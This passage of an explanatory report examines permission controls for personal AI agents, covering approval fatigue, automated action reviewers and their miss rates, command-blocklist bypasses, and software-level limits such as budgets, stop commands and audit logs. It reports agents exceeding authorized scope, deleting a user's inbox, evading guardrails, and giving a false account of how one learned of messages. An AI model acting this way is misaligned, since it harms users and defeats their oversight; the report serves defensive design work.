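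Fatigue probably doesn't explain the differences between the groups, because the people with rules saw far fewer prompts than those under runtime approval and approved more overreach. They also took about nine seconds over each prompt, which is too long for pure reflex. People with an automated reviewer saw ten prompts each, slightly fewer than the people with rules, but approved only 46% of the overreach. Yan had told them that the assistant would ask when it was unsure, so they may have taken each prompt as a warning. People who had chosen "ask me first" had no such reason for suspicion, since the assistant was only doing what they had told it to. This explanation fits the figures, but Yan didn't test it.

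The exact percentages are tentative. They come from a single-author preprint whose participants had no money or private messages at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after random assignment had ended. Among participants recruited before then, the gap between the rules group and the runtime approval group was somewhat larger, at 25.0 points, but only 16 of those participants had set rules. The three designs also differed in several ways at once, so the experiment can't show that writing rules makes people more permissive.

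The study does show that "ask me first" is a weaker safeguard than it looks. For private information, "never" would have blocked both overreach actions and nothing else, yet 23 of 35 participants chose "ask". Their choice was still reasonable because they didn't know what would come up that day, and on another day they might have wanted the agent to check whether a refund had arrived. Participants felt equally in control in all three groups, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how much a design protects them.

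### When people stop reading the prompts

Yan's simulated day took about eleven minutes, whereas people may use an agent for months. The best evidence on longer use comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the share was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

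If 97 of every 100 prompts concern harmless commands, a careful user should approve 97 of them, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

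Tiring of prompts could explain the fall, but it can't fully explain the approvals, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, and others may not have cared much because nothing of their own was at risk in the test environment. Anthropic also doesn't explain how it chose when to make each swap. If the people who had clicked quickly through 50 prompts were careless from the start, part of the decline comes from differences between testers rather than fatigue.

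When asked to approve actions at runtime, Yan's participants refused about 60% of overreach actions and allowed 94% of necessary ones. The two experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but Yan's prompts described actions in everyday language, such as posting publicly that the user was travelling, which people can judge more easily than a shell command. Claude Code's own figures are consistent with this. Users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They can see from a plan what the agent intends to do, and they are likely to have an opinion about that.

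Many users avoid the prompts. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The habit is common, though Friedman's remark that everyone he knows runs coding agents this way would be an exaggeration if applied to users in general. Clicking "don't ask again" also turns a hurried runtime approval into a standing permission, which is how Robb's "allow always" came to cover buyers he had never heard of.

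### How often a second model gets it wrong

Anthropic addresses this problem with auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In late October, Anthropic announced it would extend the default to most of its Claude apps, so the design now matters to people who don't write software.

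Most actions never reach the reviewer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that tools that can only read or search run without review, as do edits to files inside the project folder. Other actions, including shell commands and connections to outside services, go through a fast yes-or-no filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model examines it again, reasoning step by step. The reviewer sees only what the user wrote and what the agent is trying to do. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision.

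When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user how to proceed.

In Anthropic's first tests, the full system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

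*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tests whether agents exceed the authority they were given. It describes a similar mistake by a model that judged completed runs. The model counted an action as within scope because of background information, while a human read the permission more narrowly. A broad order such as "do whatever it takes" makes this mistake more likely, because the reviewer may take it as consent to almost anything.

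The first independent test gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted targets were easy to confuse with others. In a typical task, the user wanted to cancel an old computing job belonging to one ticket, while similar jobs belonged to other tickets or other people. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that went beyond what the user had permitted.

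More than a third of the 253 actions were file edits that the reviewer never saw. If the agent couldn't find the command for cancelling a job, it could get the same result by editing the file that listed the jobs. Even among the 160 actions it did examine, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

| Test | What the reviewer had to judge | Unsafe actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
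|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | Real cases of agents going too far, and ordinary work | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | Ambiguous tasks with similar targets side by side | 70% | 32% |
| Anthropic, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | No figure |

Ji and colleagues stress that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they built their tasks to be difficult. Anthropic has also strengthened the reviewer since the spring. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked the reviewer with synthetic examples, Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Still, the table shows that a single error rate for automated review means little without a description of the cases behind it, because the reviewer does well when an action is plainly dangerous but badly when the decision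 depends on which of several similar things the user meant.

In the August experiment, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only six that auto mode had allowed. This is strong evidence that a model is better than a distracted person at spotting obvious danger, although it comes from the company that sells the product and was about to change the default. Nobody has run the same experiment on ambiguous requests, where the user has an advantage over any reviewer because she knows which job she meant to cancel.

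A sensible design would use the model to filter requests and leave the doubtful ones to the user. Thomas reports in *GitHub Copilot généralise les autorisations assistées dans ses outils de développement* that GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, now has an assisted mode that lets clearly safe requests run and holds the rest for a person.

Yan's automated review worked this way too, but its reviewer caught all seven overreach actions and sent them to the user, along with three necessary ones. If it had let 17% of the overreach through, the share blocked would have fallen from 54% to about 45%, only about five points above the group with its own rules. The experiment therefore shows how this design performs with an unusually good reviewer.

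### What users can see and change

Users can't correct an automated reviewer if they don't know it made the decision. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026 and found that they mostly offered a choice between frequent prompts and automated review that users could barely see or control.

With its "Needs approval" setting on, Anthropic's Claude chatbot once created an email draft without asking, and a technical record marked the action as not requiring approval. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission from their request. A draft does little harm, but users who chose "Needs approval" would reasonably expect to decide for themselves. Users could prevent such silent approvals only by blocking the tool entirely. OpenAI's Codex handled this better because automated review had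 a separate switch that was off by default.

Michael and Roesner also examined 21 proposed permission systems, most of them from academic papers. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that gives the same answer every time. None fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial products allowed this.

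Some researchers want software to learn what each user would decide. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about what data an agent should be able to use and built a model to predict their choices. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes Hedwig, which uses developers' decisions to learn when a coding agent should ask for their input. These methods could spare users many prompts. But Yan's participants approved 24 of the 56 actions that they had earlier said an assistant should never take. A model trained on their earlier answers would have predicted those 24 decisions wrongly, while one trained on their approvals would have learned to allow actions they had said they didn't want. It isn't clear which model would serve them better.

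Anthropic's personal agent, Claude Duet, combines several of these methods. Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026) reports that Duet asks before it makes a payment, deletes information or sends a potentially sensitive message. A separate automated check tests whether the action matches what the user wanted. Payments need approval every time, so one hurried approval can't authorize later payments. Because of approval fatigue, Anthropic says it will keep adjusting how often Duet asks.

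### Rules about spending, sending, deleting and reading

The rules in Yan's experiment avoided technical names. Agents act through tools that developers name and describe for other developers, and an agent may discover new ones during a task. Few people could say whether they approve of a tool called "transactions_list", but most have a view on whether software should read their bank records. A rule about private information also applies to tools from different companies, including ones the user has never heard of.

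An approval rule needs two labels to cover an agent reading a bank record. One describes the action (a read) and the other describes the data (financial). A system that checked only the action would handle reading a bank statement the same way as reading a weather forecast.

The categories can still be too broad. "Spend money" covered both the $35 airport ride that the day's tasks required and the $25 lounge pass that nobody had requested. A "never" rule would have blocked both purchases, and a "do it automatically" rule would have allowed both. Participants' "never" rules blocked 11 necessary actions. Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules based on a user's decisions. For example, after a user approves several messages to the same person, it could offer to stop asking for approval of messages to that person but continue asking for new recipients.

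Software also has to put each tool in the right category. Yan built a program that gives a language model a tool's name, description and expected inputs and asks it to label the tool's actions. For comparison, three people independently labelled 120 tools, and Yan used 20 of those tools to refine the model's instructions. On the other 100, the model's label for the main action matched the people's for 90 tools, but its full set of action labels matched exactly for only 69. The second figure is lower because many tools do more than one thing, and the model may label a tool as editing files but miss that it also deletes them.

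Searching each tool's name and description for words such as "delete" reached exact agreement on only 43.3% of all 120 tools, compared with 72.5% for the model. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so accuracy on everyday tools might be higher.

Because of these errors, 14% of the tools that should have been stopped got through when Yan simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. Sending uncertain cases to the user only reduced this to 11%, because the model had labelled most of the mistakes with high confidence. The action labels also changed between runs for five of the ten difficult tools that the model labelled ten times each. Its labels for the sensitivity of a tool's data, which a rule about bank records depends on, matched people's labels only 77.8% of the time. None of this affected the experiment with participants, because Yan had checked its labels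 beforehand. Yan concludes that the program isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

### Where watching fits

Fetching a frame from Friedman's kitchen camera is hard to place in these categories. It doesn't spend, send or delete anything. It does read data, but Yan's list of sensitive data covers health, finances, location, personal communications, and credentials or identity, and an ordinary picture of a kitchen doesn't clearly belong to any of them. In the experiment, actions outside the four categories ran automatically. Yan's actual program instead asks the user when no rule applies.

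Adding home cameras to the list would help, but software that checks one action at a time still can't detect monitoring. A single frame might look harmless, showing a kettle and a man's back. An agent that took one frame at each of its 32 daily wake-ups would have 224 after a week, enough to show when he gets up, when he eats and who visits him.

Runtime approval would reveal the pattern, since the user would receive 32 prompts a day. But he would pass his fiftieth on the second day, and by then he might be approving them without looking. If he had chosen "do it automatically" for the camera so that he could check on parcels, he might not notice the pattern at all.

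Automated review has a different gap in that it may not stop an agent from watching the user through a camera. In Claude Code, reading a saved picture from a file would skip the reviewer. A camera request made through a shell command or an outside service would reach the reviewer, which has access to the agent's earlier actions and so could in principle detect repeated requests. But its default rules concern destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing checks on shared systems, and none covers watching the user. Ji and colleagues excluded read-only actions from their test because such actions change nothing and so are "not relevant to permission decisions". That is reasonable for cancelling computer jobs, but reading from a camera needs permission even though it changes nothing.

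The agent would do better to ask about the whole series before it starts, so that the user knows how often it plans to look, when it will stop and what it will keep. It could ask, "May I check the kitchen camera every half-hour until six today, and delete the pictures afterwards?" The user would then be judging something closer to a plan than to a single action, and Claude Code's users reject plans 13 times as often as individual requests.

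## Limits that do not depend on approval

Suppose the user agrees to camera checks every half hour until six, then goes out without his phone. The checks will end at six only if the model keeps to the agreement or the software cuts off its camera access. A newer version of a model can be worse at keeping to such limits. In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer version of the model that runs its personal agents, called dots. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, a safety executive said it "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization".

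Limits in the software still apply when the user is asleep or approves requests without reading them. They also apply after the user says "whatever it takes", because that phrase can change what the model tries to do but doesn't give it any new access.

### Rules outside the model

The basic design puts the user's standing permissions in a separate program between the agent and its tools. Yan's program works this way and applies the strictest rule when several cover the same call. Context compaction can't erase these rules because they are stored outside the conversation. If Yue had been able to set "delete nothing" as such a rule, her agent could not have emptied her inbox, even after losing her order.

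The rules need to be stored where the agent can't edit them. OpenClaw can change files on its own machine, and the agent that attacked Shambaugh could rewrite the file that defined its personality. Microsoft warns that a control within the agent's reach is "just one tool call away from being bypassed". In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, Jaloza (2026) describes how Microsoft moved control of an agent for its Azure cloud service out of the model and into the software around it. At home, the rule-checking program could run under a separate account or on a second computer, but most people won't set this up unless the product does it for them.

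Safeguards that block only some ways of doing something are especially weak against a persistent agent. Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026) describes new Meta models that can try other approaches when they run into difficulties. This is useful when a website is down, but if a rule blocks one way to delete a file, the agent may try another.

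Tests of such rules have had mixed results. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers on how software can constrain coding agents. One system, the Open Agent Passport, checks a policy before each tool call. With a strict policy, it reduced attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. Another project, ShellSieve, tested 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub by having a language model propose ways around them and running the proposals in a sealed environment. Depending on the kind of bypass, 69.0% to 98.6% of the lists were vulnerable.

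A list of forbidden commands fails whenever another command has the same effect. For example, a ban on the delete command may not stop a short script that deletes the same files. A list of permitted commands is safer, but it also blocks harmless actions that nobody thought to include.

The Passport result concerns attackers, so it doesn't show how well the system would restrain an agent that is trying to help. Qu and colleagues had measured that problem, but Rashidi found that none of the access-control papers in the review addresses it. The reviewed systems also rely on the policy writer being honest, and they don't address mistakes in the policy. This is a serious gap for ordinary users. Robb effectively wrote a policy when he chose "allow always", and according to Meta, the software enforced it correctly.

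### One sensor, one purpose

When a user connects a camera, the software usually records that the agent may use it, but not what for. A purpose-bound permission would also record the job and an end date:

$$g = (\text{kitchen camera},\ \text{read a frame},\ \text{home security},\ \text{until 31 March})$$

The software would allow a request only if it matched a current permission on all four points. Friedman could then have used his cameras to see his house without the agent also using them to pursue a hydration goal.

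The same command fetches a camera frame for either job, so the software can't check the purpose directly. It can instead run each job in a separate session with its own credentials. Only the security session would have a credential for the camera, so the hydration session couldn't open it, whatever the agent's reasons. To use the camera for hydration, the agent would have to ask the user, and access would stay blocked unless the user approved.

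Researchers have built parts of this design into three systems that Yan describes. Progent generates rules that cover both a tool and the details of a request, so a rule could allow the camera tool only for the front door. Conleash reuses an earlier approval only within stated limits, so approval for the front door camera would not carry over to the kitchen. MiniScope reconstructs the permission levels of online services from the settings they use to give other apps access. Yan points out that such systems mostly define permissions in technical terms that suit developers better than families.

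To keep permissions from outlasting the work they were meant for, PORTICO, another system in Rashidi's review, issues temporary credentials and withdraws them as soon as the subtask ends. IsolateGPT keeps an agent's third-party components apart and lets them interact only through defined channels. This added less than 30% overhead on most of the queries tested, so the extra computing needed for this kind of separation seems acceptable.

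Shared memory can make a limit on which sessions can use the camera ineffective. If the security session writes "in the kitchen at three, no drink" in a common notes file, the hydration session can read that note without opening the camera. Each job therefore needs its own notes, or the software has to apply the camera's restrictions to anything the agent writes after using the camera.

Separation also makes the agent less useful. An agent confined to Friedman's calendar would never have suggested that he was dehydrated. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's Dots explained* says that dots, like other personal agents, work best with broad access. Hed Kovetz, a cybersecurity expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, would love the help but doesn't trust any commercial agent with his email, bank details or health records. Purpose-bound access would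 give people like him an option between full access and none.

Businesses can already buy something similar. OpenAI says each agent in its Presence product starts with a specific job and receives only the knowledge and system access the job requires. Consumers get coarser controls; Meta, for example, lets Muse users decide whether the agent can send email or only read it.

### Stopping without the model's cooperation

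Yue's messages asked the model to stop. A dependable stop command would go to the software that runs the agent, which would end the current process, refuse further tool calls, cancel scheduled wake-ups and withdraw the agent's credentials. Otherwise the agent could resume the goal at its next wake-up half an hour later, or a program it had started elsewhere could continue working. The command should also work from a phone, since Yue had to run to her computer.

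Wang and colleagues list "no timely intervention" and "intervention or handoff failure" as separate kinds of failure because they differ in what the user could have done. A better stop command mainly helps people who notice a problem while it is happening, and doesn't help someone who learns the next morning that an agent deleted his files overnight.

An immediate stop can also leave a job half done, with the old flight cancelled and the new one not yet booked. The software can save a list of unfinished steps for the user. It shouldn't let the agent finish them first, because whether the agent stops would then depend partly on the model.

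### Budgets and end dates

A budget limits how many actions of a given kind the agent may take before the user renews it. If $B_k$ is the budget for actions of kind $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the most harm that one such action can do, then

$$\text{total harm} \le \sum_k B_k\,\ell_k$$

however badly the model misreads its instructions, provided that the software covers every kind of action and counts correctly. With a cap of ten messages a day, Boyd's agent could not have sent more than 500 in a burst. A cap of two camera frames a day would allow 14 a week instead of the 224 that an agent could collect by looking at every wake-up. Automated review sets no such ceiling, because a reviewer that misses a fixed share of bad actions will miss more of them as the agent tries more.

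Budgets help little when a single action does most of the damage. One message gave a stranger Robb's address. A budget can also run out at a bad time, such as when a cancelled flight means the agent has to contact several hotels. The user can raise the cap, but that brings back approval prompts.

End dates matter because agents seem less careful when they act on a schedule. *CONTRA* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) looked for harmless-looking settings that lead an OpenClaw-style agent to do something harmful without being told to. Using 473 popular skills, a language model proposed 1,590 harmful actions, such as raising a speaker's volume to an unsafe level. A second program then repeatedly rewrote the agent's personality, memory and task files and ran the agent with simulated tools. It found settings that produced the harmful action in 39.2% of cases.

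That figure doesn't show how often ordinary agents misbehave, because the program tried up to 125 variations until it found a failure. The main test used only one open model, Gemma4-31b, although smaller tests found similar problems in others. The patterns in the failures are more useful here. Agents sometimes gave an ambiguous instruction its most extreme meaning, and scheduled tasks led to unconfirmed actions more often than direct requests did. An instruction like "whatever it takes" saved in a heartbeat checklist would combine both risks.

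The software could end a standing goal after two weeks unless the user renews it. It would also have to remove the goal from the checklist and the memory files, or a later session might pick it up again. OpenClaw's default prompt includes an instruction not to revive old tasks, but that works only if the model follows it. With an end date, useful goals such as paying the rent would also lapse if the user did not renew them.

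### Delay and undo

A delay gives users time to undo an action they approved carelessly. The software can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or keep deleted files in a bin for a month. Users don't have to do anything more unless they change their minds.

Undo works best for files. According to Rashidi, the YoloFS paper reviewed 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent systems and found that users often had to choose between giving the agent unrestricted access to files and constantly approving its actions. YoloFS is a file system that instead holds an agent's changes for review and keeps snapshots so that the user can correct them. A second system, DeltaBox, saves only what has changed and can restore an earlier state within milliseconds. A third design groups an agent's actions so that the software can reverse them together, and it succeeded every time in its developers'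 own tests. Any of these could probably have saved the 15 years of family photographs that Claude Cowork removed, with little overhead.

Restoring a snapshot can't recall a sent message or undo the disclosure of an address. A delay helps in these cases only if somebody checks the message before the delay ends, so the software might hold a message containing a home address until the user has opened it. Some buyers would lose patience and go elsewhere. Delays therefore have to vary with the action, from none for a draft to an indefinite hold for something that could put the user in danger.

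Companies tend to rely on user approval for high-risk actions. Business Standard's *OpenAI takes on Meta with always-on Dots agent in enterprise AI push* reports that dots need explicit consent to change passwords or permanently delete data. Meta likewise recommends human confirmation before its new models do anything irreversible. Both measures are sensible, but they don't protect a user who confirms without reading. If deleted data stayed recoverable for a month, that user could still restore it.

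Once an agent has looked through a camera, nobody can undo it, but the software can limit where the picture goes. A small program running in the user's home could check whether the picture shows someone drinking, send only "yes" or "no" to the main model, and delete the picture, so the company that runs the model would never receive it. A machine would still be watching the user, but it would keep far less.

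### A log that the agent doesn't write

Muse gave Aten a false explanation of how it knew about his messages. To check such an explanation, a user needs a log written by the software that handles the tool calls and stored where the agent can't change it. Each entry would give the time, the job, the data requested and where the data went. The log has to include every time the agent reads data, as well as when it sends or deletes it, or it won't reveal monitoring.

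OpenAI documents a log of this kind for some business customers. Its *Workspace agents security overview* describes unchangeable files that each cover about ten minutes and record what triggered an agent, which connections it used and what happened to its memory. 99% of events appear within half an hour, which is fast enough for an investigation but too slow to interrupt an agent that is emptying an inbox. Meta promises Muse users a "complete audit trail", but its launch announcement doesn't specify which program writes it.

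Few people will read thousands of log entries, so a weekly line such as "kitchen camera: 14 looks, all for hydration" would reveal a habit more clearly than the full log. Even a log without pictures shows when somebody was at home, so the software should delete old entries. A log also can't show what the agent concluded. An entry for a blood test doesn't reveal whether the agent was thinking about water, alcohol or pregnancy.

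### People who never set a rule

A dinner guest can't set a budget or read the owner's log, but a visible sign would at least let her know that software is examining a security camera's images. A light could turn on each time the agent fetches an image. It would have to be separate from the camera's usual light, which may stay on all day whether or not an agent is fetching images. The camera would control this light so that the model couldn't turn it off. The light wouldn't help a child or anyone else who doesn't know what it means.

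A better default would discard any frame that shows more than one person before it reaches the model. The software would have to examine each frame first, but it could do this inside the house. It would sometimes miss a person in the background, and the owner couldn't be checked on by camera whenever he had company. Most guests would probably find these drawbacks acceptable.

OpenAI's Computer History, which keeps a record of what someone does on a computer, has a few default limits that do not depend on approval. According to *Dear diary*, a blog post by the security software company Kaspersky, the feature is off until the user turns it on. It never records audio, and it logs only the window title of a video call unless someone turns on live captions, in which case it can log more. Without captions, the other people on the call are protected without having to ask.

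None of this would have done much to protect Shambaugh. A rule that held back public posts about named individuals might have stopped the attack on him, but the agent's operator could have chosen not to install it. Bystanders depend on the companies that build agents and the sites where agents post, such as GitHub, to impose limits that users can't turn off.

### What the products have been shown to do

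Most public information about the safeguards in Muse and dots comes from the companies that make them. Meta keeps Sentinel, the agent that checks Muse's actions, separate from Muse at the system level. Axios reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or send it to the user. Muse never sees the user's passwords. AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant* reports that Muse works with placeholders, and other software inserts the real credentials just as a request leaves the machine. Muse therefore can't reveal the passwords, but it can still misuse the accounts.

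Reports about Muse are less reassuring because they show that its safeguards can fail, though not how often. According to AI Central, which relays a Reuters report, Meta employees were still testing Muse in its launch week. In some of these tests, Muse got around guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, and its monitoring turned itself off without explanation. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* adds that a previously unknown vulnerability came to light 13 days after the launch and that Meta has since patched it.

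OpenAI limits what dots can do when they have no assigned task. They may look for ways to help, but The Indian Express reports that in this mode they can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser. This should prevent most unrequested purchases and deletions, but it would not prevent monitoring, because an agent looking through a camera is only reading data. According to OpenAI, users can also step in at any time and set custom rules.

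Another OpenAI document, *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, describes limits on what a user can allow through careless approval. A saved approval can't override an employer's restrictions, the connected service's own permissions or OpenAI's safety protections. OpenAI also doesn't offer "always allow" for actions that need extra safety review.

OpenClaw added full backups in October 2026, in *v2026.10.1*. Its approval settings and built-in stop command also work outside the model. But the person who installs OpenClaw still configures most of these safeguards, and Yue's case shows that a stop command is little use to someone who doesn't know the right words.

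### Which problem each control addresses

| Problem | Controls that help | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Misjudged scope | Access limited to the job, budgets, delay and undo | The agent can misuse access that the job really needs. |
| Lost instruction | Rules stored outside the conversation, end dates | A limit that the user mentioned only in chat can still disappear. |
| Excess permission | Purpose-bound access, budgets, end dates | The software faithfully enforces a user's mistake. |
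| Crossed limit | Rules and credentials out of the agent's reach, a stop command for the process, an independent log | The enforcing software may have bugs, or the agent may find an action that the rule doesn't cover. |
| Intrusion within scope | Budgets for looking and messaging, visible signs, defaults for bystanders | Software can't easily judge a cruel tone, a bad moment or an unwelcome conclusion. |

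Lost instructions look like the easiest gap to narrow. When a user writes "leave the bedroom camera alone", the software could show him a proposed lasting rule. A model would have to translate the sentence into that rule and might get it wrong, but he could see the mistake and correct it.

It is harder to limit an agent that misjudges the scope of its task. An agent that sends reminders needs permission to send messages, and that permission doesn't prevent it from falsely writing that someone's doctor is worried about him. A rule limiting the number and recipients of messages wouldn't catch the lie, but automated review might.

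### A bounded request for water

Users can close some of these gaps by asking for less. xAI's *Approvals, security, and privacy* advises users of its Grok Bot to state which actions the agent can take and where it must stop. In its example, the bot may draft a change to an advertising budget but not change the campaign or message the agency. OpenAI warns against open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". Friedman's request could be rewritten along the same lines:

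> Help me finish one bottle of water by noon and another by six. You may send me up to four text messages a day. Take my word for whether I drank. Don't use cameras, microphones, my location, my medical data or other people's messages for this. If I ignore two reminders in a row, leave it until tomorrow. Stop on 28 February, or whenever I write "stop water". If you think anything else would help, suggest it in one of those messages and wait for my answer.

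The software can enforce much of this without relying on the model:

| Part of the request | Limit | How the software can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Two bottles, each with a deadline | It can end the day's task at six, but the model has to judge the progress. |
| Permitted means | Four texts a day, only to him | It caps the messages and blocks other recipients. |
| Forbidden data | Cameras, microphones, location, medical data, other people's messages | It gives the hydration session no access to them. |
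| Escalation limit | Two ignored reminders | It holds further messages until the next day. |
| End date | 28 February | It deletes the goal and its scheduled checks. |
| Way to stop | "Stop water" | It recognizes the words before the model receives them. |

The most important change to the request may be replacing "make sure" with "take my word for whether I drank", so the agent no longer has a reason to look for proof. A user who chooses the new wording has to accept that he will sometimes say yes without having drunk anything, and that he will probably drink less than he would with a camera on him.

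The new wording can't cover every situation. He might buy a water meter that reports each use of the kitchen tap, and the list of forbidden data doesn't mention meter readings. The final sentence should cover this, since it requires the agent to suggest any new method and wait for an answer. If a doctor told him to limit his fluids, the reminders would continue until he changed the goal or the agent learned of the advice. A reminder might also appear on his screen while he was showing it to colleagues. And if he later told the agent to "improve my health" without setting any limits, the agent could start using the camera again to pursue that second goal.

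Emergencies are the hardest case. If he fainted in the kitchen, he would presumably want the agent to use the camera and call for help. But if the ban had an exception for emergencies, an agent could get around it by treating mild dehydration as an emergency. It would be safer to set up fall detection as a separate job with its own access to the camera and its own rule about whom to call.

### Two ways to build a personal agent

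When Friedman described starting with a safe product and adding capabilities, one of his hosts, John Collison, interrupted to say that it would be "so lame and boring and gimped". Friedman described the alternative, adding safety to a capable product, as trying to "climb the nines", or raising reliability from 99% to 99.9% and beyond. An agent that takes 50 actions a day would still fail about 1.5 times a month at 99.9% reliability, and about once every seven months at 99.99%.

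The best argument for starting with capability is that nobody knows beforehand what people will want. A cautious team designing a health app probably would not have connected it to a car, yet Friedman was happy to stop for magnesium. Experiments also show designers which safeguards they need. What happened to Yue's inbox, for example, showed the need for stop commands. If the safe product is too limited, users may turn off its protections or choose an unrestricted one.

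The argument for starting with safety is that too little access is easier to notice and correct than too much. If an agent has too little access, a task fails and the user can add what is missing. If it has too much, the user may not notice until the agent uses it, and nobody can then take back what it has read or sent. Making an agent highly reliable also takes many failures, some of which will affect guests and strangers who never agreed to help test it.

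Enforcement outside the model can partly combine the two approaches. In Microsoft's design, the agent stays fully capable inside its own environment, and a layer outside controls what it can affect. This suits an agent that writes code or analyses documents. A personal agent is harder to contain because much of its value comes from access to the user's accounts and devices, and each connection gives it another way to affect the outside world.

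Starting with capability is reasonable for work that affects only the user and is easy to reverse, such as drafts and files with snapshots, but the case for starting with safety is stronger for cameras, medical records and messages to other people. Friedman could have begun with text reminders and given the agent access to his cameras only if the reminders didn't work.
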